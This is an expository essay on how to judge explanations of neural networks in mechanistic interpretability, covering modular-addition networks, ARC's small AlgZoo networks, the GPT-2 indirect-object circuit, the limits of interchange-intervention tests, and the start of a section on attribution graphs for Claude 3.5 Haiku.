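They propose distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and being explained by it. A system implements an algorithm if some translation, however contrived, makes the interventions match. They accept this generous standard because the algorithm then shows, at least in principle, how to control the system. But an algorithm that a system implements in this sense may explain very little about it.

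They think it would be hard to ask for more than such a match if we wanted to understand one device, at one moment, on a complete list of inputs. We are almost never in that position. Usually we have seen only a sample of the system's behaviour, and the task may not be sharply defined. We want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, so the translations that matter are the ones that help us predict that.

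Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we think she uses the two-step method. We would expect her to cope when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided she can tell the directions apart, because she only has to apply the comparison she already makes to the arrows. This prediction depends on her actually making that comparison. If we had found "same expression" in her brain only through a contrived translation, we would have no reason to expect an arrow to set the same variable correctly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

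This seems right as a standard for choosing between descriptions, but a direct translation doesn't guarantee good predictions. The thirteen-variable network needs no translation, and its two-step description still fails at (1, 200), so we also have to test descriptions on new inputs.

A simple map can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it affects nothing. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A rotation can define a new variable halfway between the two. If we take its value from a sentence about a woman and put it into one about a man, the activation moves by 1 along the gender neuron and by 1 along the verb direction. If the move along the verb direction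 is large enough to change "is" to "are", gender appears to control the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found real examples in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a description must match the network under intervention to be faithful, but that matching is not enough. By Geiger, Harding and Icard's generous standard, a claim based on a parasite feature that matched on every intervention would be true but unexplanatory. But the claim that the network uses gender to choose its verbs is false. In the invented case, ordinary sentences are enough to show this, because the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman".

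## Networks that learned modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is twelve, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Small networks trained on this task have become a standard test case in interpretability, and several groups have explained them in turn. Unlike the thirteen-variable network, these networks got their weights from training, so nobody knew in advance what method they used.

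### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. It had over 200,000 weights, a middle layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. It gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and its answer was the one with the highest logit. After training on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

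According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works with angles. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w is 360k/113 degrees and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores this angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then finds the cosine and sine of w(a + b) from the coordinates of the two points, using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

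and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For example, 5 + 4 is 2 with a modulus of 7. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. At frequency 2, every angle is twice as large.

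| Possible answer c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the answer 2 leads by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency widens the lead to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, wrong answers score much closer to the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

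### How much of the network the account recovers

The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of one frequency each, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with their own sets of three or four frequencies.

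The fall in loss means that whatever the five cosines leave out does not help the network add. But because the formula does better than the network, it does not describe the network exactly. An explanation of how the network adds can ignore the remaining 5 per cent, but that remainder may be needed to explain why the network is less confident about one pair than another.

The account also explained a puzzle about training. Networks like this one first memorise their training examples, do badly on new ones for thousands of rounds, and then improve abruptly, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training when restricted to the five frequencies it ended up using. They found that the rotation method began forming at about round 1,400, although performance on new pairs did not jump until around round 10,000.

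They did not explain how the middle layer computes the cosine and sine of w(a + b), which its activations contain. Computing those takes products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly. An attention head can, by scaling one number's coordinates by a proportion that depends on the other number. But only two of the four heads did this, each at a single frequency, so the neurons must have produced the products for the other three frequencies.

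### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what a network does when its attention can't multiply. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight. Both learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles. The transformer with ordinary attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues named the clock, while the one with fixed attention used another, which they named the pizza.

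In the pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle to get their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint's angle is half of w(a + b), or half a turn away from that, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

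The two methods produce different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so the network can't use the midpoint to pick out the right answer. The table shows three sums that equal 2 modulo 7, with the same two frequencies as before.

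| Sum | Distance from centre, frequency 1 | Distance from centre, frequency 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 | Clock score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 + 4 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 | 2 |
| 6 + 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 2 |

The fixed-attention network behaved as the pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent overall and zero for pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. With one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The pizza formula averages the two points, so a small change to either should have the same effect on a logit. The effects had a similarity of 99 per cent in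 this network and 33 per cent in the one with ordinary attention.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. The networks switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, with wider networks switching at a higher strength, and some may have combined the two. Most of the networks they trained fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and roughly a tenth of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles accurately enough to pass their test. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or on a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later study.

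### The middle layer as a sum of rectangles

Zhong and colleagues knew that the middle layer doubles the angle because they had run every possible input through it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so. Each neuron has an angle φ that sets which midpoints it responds to, and its effect on the logits depends on 2φ. The neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, where each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with a known value:

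∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. Multiplying this by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the pizza score. The real network has 512 neurons, and its sums differ from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks this way. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons.

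In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the pizza formula only 86 per cent. They had expected the pizza formula to fit best because the network had fixed attention. They traced the difference to a weaker signal that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. This signal adds most to the right answer's score when the two numbers are opposite each other, which is when the pizza score vanishes, so the two signals together produce logits like a clock's. When they separated out the part of the computation that uses absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of that part and the clock formula 85 per cent.

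Zhong and colleagues had already found the circles with doubled frequencies and derived the same formula for them, but they thought these circles had little effect on the finished network's predictions. Anyone who compared the two formulas only with the full logits would have chosen the clock formula and been wrong about the network's steps.

### Accounts that cover both methods

Some later work treats the clock and the pizza as versions of one algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and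 the answer is the number in both sets.

A prime modulus such as 113 can't be divided up like this, but a frequency can still narrow down the answer approximately. At frequency 14, the right answer and the numbers 8 or 16 away on either side all score highly. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the one that scores highly at all the frequencies.

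They proved that, if neurons follow simple waves, the number of frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention. In networks of one to four layers, they also replaced the neurons with fitted waves, and accuracy did not fall under most training conditions. The deeper layers of transformers needed extra terms in the fit.

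*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that both methods approximate the same geometric map, from two points on a circle to one, and differ only in the intermediate steps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also explains how two-layer networks acquire their frequencies. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and their initial strengths and phases determine which one dominates.

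These accounts are more general because they leave out the steps on which the clock and the pizza differ. The approximate-coset account predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will need, but not that a pizza circle will fail on opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why networks with a trainable input layer end up using only a handful of frequencies when simpler networks use all of them. They ask whether the networks with a trainable input layer learn something that everyone has missed.

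### Networks that combine shuffles

Numbers under modular addition form a group, a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row gives an operation in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the rotation account to groups in general. They proposed that a network represents each operation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices, with the rotations used for modular addition as a simple case.

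Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. One coset, for example, contains every shuffle that moves the top card to third place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to fourth place and the second moves the fourth card to third, the combined shuffle must be in this coset. McCracken and colleagues say this finding refutes the idea that all such networks multiply matrices, though it also fits their own account, which is based on cosets.

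The two accounts overlap more than the word "refute" suggests. The usual matrix for a shuffle contains only 0s and 1s, and the entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 exactly when the shuffle moves the top card to third position. Each entry therefore records whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. A researcher who finds this value in a network could describe it either way. To find out whether the network multiplies matrices, the researcher would have to examine how later layers use the value.

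### Which accounts were false

Nanda and colleagues' formula for the logits is still approximately true of the network they studied. Their account left out how the ReLU neurons multiply, so it is coarse but not false. The integral adds detail to the pizza account without contradicting it. But the claim that the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points is false for the fixed-attention networks, even though the clock formula fits their logits well. Zhong and colleagues also seem to have been wrong that the doubled circles hardly matter, at least for the network's confidence in its answers.

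If Stander and colleagues are right, the matrix account does not hold for all networks trained on groups, though it could still hold for some. In each of these cases, researchers were mistaken about steps they had not examined closely or networks they had not yet studied. A good fit to the outputs did not rule out either kind of mistake, and other researchers have proved that many accounts can fit one network.

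### Proofs as a measure of an account

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues suggested a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The test is whether an account of a network can shorten a proof that the network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. Running the network on every input gives the exact share without any understanding of the network, but requires a very long computation. An account shortens the proof by letting us treat many inputs together. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. If the explanation is false, the bound is still valid, but it will probably be too weak to be useful.

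Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The more they understood about a network, the shorter they could make the proof. Shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds, but less so when the account is more faithful. They call their evidence preliminary. Their transformers had attention but no ReLU layer.

Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the ReLU layer of their modular-addition network. Ignoring constant factors, checking this layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers takes about 228 million steps, while a proof whose length grows in proportion to the number of weights would take about 69,000. They achieved a proof of this shorter kind for the integral. The true error is 3 to 5 per cent, but the proof guarantees only that it is below a limit of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency.

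Yip and colleagues explain that the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but they don't know how to prove this quickly. Gross and colleagues had a related problem. Their account left small errors with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all shift the output in the same direction. A loose bound may therefore mean that the account is false, that it leaves out too much, or that nobody has found a better proof. A short proof with a tight bound is good evidence for an account, since a false account would be unlikely to produce both. Wu and colleagues, who in 2024 gave another account of networks trained on groups, also used this method. But the method measures how much computation an account saves, and a computer can check a proof that no person could follow.

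### Very small networks that nobody can fully explain

*AlgZoo* is a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but has not succeeded.

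ARC sets a demanding standard for explanations. It treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy, derived from the weights without running the network on sample inputs. One test is whether this estimate is as accurate as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC also measures, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation doesn't account for or that have to be checked one by one. The total should be no more than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network.

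The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two logits follows a simple linear formula. In two regions, the formula's coefficients for the two numbers should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC calculated from this mismatch that the network would be wrong about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the measured rate. Its account therefore covers the network's mistakes as well as its method. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation, so a much deeper network could have more regions than weights.

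The 432-weight network reads ten numbers in turn and gives the position of the second largest with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC has worked out part of the network's method. One neuron holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest exceeds that earlier maximum. After 3, 8 and 9, they would hold 8 and 1. Other neurons track the largest number with one of the recent inputs left out. This is useful because the maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second largest number.

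ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handmade one. Its analysis relies on five neurons that have few strong connections, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The trained network is wrong nearly 5 per cent of the time, far more often than the handmade one, so the handmade design can't explain the trained network's error rate. The five-cosine formula has the same limitation, since its loss is lower than that of the network it describes.

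Nanda and colleagues' network has about 500 times as many weights as ARC's, yet its method takes only a paragraph to describe. This is partly because they were not trying to meet ARC's standard, and partly because most of their network's neurons follow the same kind of formula at one of five frequencies, so one sentence can describe hundreds of them. The densely connected neurons in ARC's network may each need a separate description.

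Having few weights guarantees that a complete record of the network is short. It also limits the network's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. All 432 weights would fit on a page, but someone who read them still wouldn't know how the network finds the second-largest number.

Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, and ARC concludes that understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding the large ones. That seems right if the aim is a complete account that also predicts the model's mistakes. But a faithful account of how a language model performs one task requires less, and researchers could find one even if nobody has fully explained the 432-weight network.

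## A circuit in GPT-2 and random networks that pass the same test

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model does this, in what they believed was the most detailed attempt of its kind. They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

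Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong one's, which averaged 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model on this task, presumably by a stricter standard under which the right name must outscore every other word, not just the wrong name.

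### Heads that mark, suppress and copy names

According to the account, the model finds all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attributed these three steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted those 26 into seven classes.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", records that the name has occurred before, and where |
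| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Uses that copy to detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the end of the sentence, steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the end of the sentence, attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
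| Backup name mover | Copies the right name if the name movers stop working |

The researchers found the heads by working backward from the answer. To test a head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what that head sends directly to the output with what it would send for a sentence about three unrelated people. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered. They then looked for heads that influence the ones they had found, and repeated the process. To check what the name movers do, they fed names through them. The name was among a name mover's five top-ranked words in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

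The plain version's second step, "removes the repeated name", describes the result correctly but simplifies how the model produces it. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position in the sentence, and the position signal has the larger effect. The model therefore removes the name mostly by reducing attention to its position.

### What the scores covered

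To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each head outside it with that head's average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is in the sentence but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so they gave it a faithfulness score of 87 per cent. Because this score compares only outputs, it shows that the circuit can do most of the task, but not that the full model uses nothing else.

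When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, called backup heads, took over. An account that left out the backup heads could score well and still lead to a badly wrong prediction of how damage would affect the model.

They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. If the circuit is complete, the results should stay close whichever heads are removed. They were close when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, but a search for the most damaging combinations found some that left a gap of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence.) A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads had a similar faithfulness score and did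 about as badly in the search.

The account also omits the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. The model can't do the task if all of these except the first are removed, and Wang and colleagues left the question of what those layers do for later work. Their account of the heads may well be true, but they themselves showed that it is incomplete.

The circuit has since become a standard example. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of it, which the model gave when asked and which wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Anyone who uses this circuit to test an automated interpretability system now has to ask whether the system found the heads by analysing the network or reproduced them from its training data.

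### Other ways of removing the rest of the model

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the figure of 87 per cent depends heavily on how the other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing the whole output of each missing head. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the missing connections, which fits the description better, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit typically gave "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from one other sentence instead of an average, or replaced activations at every word instead of only where the circuit had no part. Some choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit put "John" ahead.

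The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before comparing the circuit with the full model or score each sentence first. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average first, both come to 2.5 and the score is 100 per cent. If we score each sentence first, we get 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they scored each sentence first. A few single sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. In other work, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

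Miller and colleagues argue that often no method of removal is the correct one, because the method partly defines the task. If the missing activations are replaced with averages, the circuit already has the information that a name comes next and only has to produce the right one. It has to determine both if they are replaced with zeros.

They illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, which calculates what share of the letters so far are x. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so the connection seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input, but essential when the activation is set to zero, which destroys the position information. Earlier researchers had tested search methods that swap activations between inputs, but graded them against the circuit that is correct when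 activations are set to zero, so the methods appeared to fail. When graded against the circuit that is correct for swapping, all three methods found it perfectly.

None of this refutes the claim that the name movers copy names, which has its own evidence. But it means we learn little from a score of "87 per cent faithful" unless we also know what replaced the rest of the model.

### How interchange-intervention accuracy works

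Wang and colleagues found the heads first and then worked out what they do. Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for its variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues used this second approach on the indirect object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person the sentence mentions first or second, and it gives the other person as the answer.

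Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how well such an algorithm matches a network:

1. Take two sentences, a base ("Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to") and a source ("Tom and Ann found a coin. Tom gave it to").
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give its variable the value from the source. In the source the giver comes first, so the algorithm now treats Juana as the giver and answers "Kristi".
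3. Run the network on both sentences and record its activation at one layer each time.
4. Apply an alignment map to both activations. This is a reversible function that turns an activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable.
5. Copy those numbers from the source's list into the base's list, reverse the map, and let the network continue from the resulting activation.
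6. Check whether the network also answers "Kristi".

The accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the two answers match. Nobody knows the right map in advance, so researchers train one to produce as many matches as possible and then score it on pairs not used in training. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried reversible neural networks as maps.

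### A proof that some map always fits

They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all possible texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation from which the rest of the network gives that answer.
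- The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own position, in the right order, with at least one position to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly when nobody intervenes.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

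The proof builds a map in which every number in the new list identifies the whole input. Suppose the list has two numbers, where the first represents the algorithm's variable and the second is extra. The map could turn the activation for the Juana sentence into (0.1, 0.1) and the one for the Tom sentence into (0.2, 0.2). There are more real numbers than possible texts, so each text can have its own number.

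Copying the first number from the source to the base gives (0.2, 0.1). No sentence produces this pair, so we can choose which activation it becomes when we reverse the map. The pair identifies both sentences, so we can work out that the algorithm would output "Kristi". We choose an activation from which the network also outputs "Kristi". The third condition guarantees that one exists. Because a network's output changes continuously, infinitely many nearby activations give the same output, enough for every mixed pair to have its own. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

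The map in this proof is an enormous lookup table. For every possible swap, it lists the algorithm's answer and an activation that will make the network give that answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer, so it need not carry out any of the algorithm's steps.

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. Geiger and colleagues describe early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states. Critics objected that this made it trivial to say that a system carries out a computation, and David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the system's parts must also match those in the computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem suggests that even matching causal relations are not enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

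### Perfect scores from untrained models

The map in the proof could be too complicated for anyone to find, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to train one for each of several Pythia language models, with sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on the indirect object task in models with random weights, at every size. The algorithm could be matched even to the two smallest models, which never learn the task with full training, and the fit was better before training than after it.

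An untrained model has not learned who gives what to whom, so it does not solve the task by checking the order of the names. The perfect score must come from the map. The theorem does not cover these results, because its last condition is that the network answers correctly by itself. Presumably, training the map can find activations that make even a random network give the required answers.

How much the map must contribute changes during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000.

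| Alignment map | Accuracy during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Nearly perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own performance |

The researchers saw the same pattern in small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With the most complex map, a randomly initialised network scored over 80 per cent on the test for a method that checks each pair and then compares the answers. In trained networks, the researchers could use linear maps to find the two intermediate answers easily in early layers but much less well in the third. With a non-linear map, they found the answers equally well in every layer. A researcher's conclusion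 about where the network holds its intermediate answers could therefore depend on the type of map used.

One algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, did not fit in practice. It stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect their map was too small, because further tests suggested the activations contained the information.

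They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers learn almost nothing about the network from a high score if they allow any map, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores in some other way.

### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Problems can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check a vast number of candidate accounts. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

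They began by testing every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543. Finally, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 such matches in total.

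One neuron can have several readings. Suppose it holds the sum of two binary inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on".

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which they found no account. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone.

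Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many such accounts conflict only if each is presented as complete. Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR by itself, but at most one can be the only circuit the network uses. Both readings of the neuron that holds a sum are also true, because its value distinguishes all three cases. We want to know which distinction the later neurons use.

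The 159 matches are a more serious problem because they passed the kind of intervention that is supposed to reveal what a network uses. A closer look at the network could separate the rival clock and pizza accounts of modular addition, but here the researchers had already tested every neuron. They suggest that anyone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several accounts, much as physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics. Accepting several accounts is reasonable for prediction, but it doesn't tell us how the network reaches its answer.

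### Restrictions that might rule out false accounts

Allowing only linear maps would have prevented the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models. This restriction makes sense if there is independent evidence that the network stores the relevant features as directions. Without that evidence, a low score might mean only that the network stores the information in another form. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. The restriction also would not rule out the accounts of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues matched gates to neurons without any rotation.

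Another proposal is to penalise complicated maps. The Pythia results support this, because the untrained model needed a much deeper map than the trained one. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much more accurate a map must be to justify an extra layer. Researchers debated the same question about probes, small models trained to read information out of activations, and never settled it. Méloux and colleagues raise a similar doubt about preferring the smallest circuit, since one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

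Comparing a trained model with a random one avoids some of this difficulty. If the same kind of map scores 100 per cent on both, the score is no evidence about what the trained model learned. If it scores far higher on the trained model, training must have made the algorithm's variable easier to find or control, though this still doesn't prove that the model uses the variable.

The remaining proposal is to require success on new inputs, since a map trained on a limited number of examples might fail on others. The answer key in the proof avoids this problem by covering every possible input. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues scored their trained maps on sentences held back from training, and some maps still scored perfectly on random models. Success on more sentences of the same kind is therefore too weak a requirement.

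They then trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy dropped sharply. This is the right sort of test because the algorithm uses only the order of the names, so changing the names should have made no difference. A failure can still be ambiguous, since a map trained on too few names might also miss a variable that the network uses.

Wang and colleagues had already tested their account on an unfamiliar kind of sentence. If the model relies on repetition to tell the two people apart, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. They therefore added a sentence about Mary's day between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John hands over some milk. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of these cases, up from 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was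 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

This is good evidence that repetition matters, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. But under the three-step account, the model should remove both names and have none left to output. It still preferred "Mary" about 77 per cent of the time, so it must have used something the account leaves out.

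## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Wang and colleagues built their account of GPT-2 from attention heads, which the model's designers had defined in advance. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method that builds accounts from features instead and does not need anyone to propose an algorithm first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the model's next word.

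The graphs do not describe Haiku directly. They describe a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate parts of Haiku.

### Features in place of neurons

The simplest tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. It has a dictionary of features, each with its own direction. Given an activation, it computes a score for every feature, sets most scores to zero, multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, and adds up the results. It is trained to rebuild the activation closely from few features.

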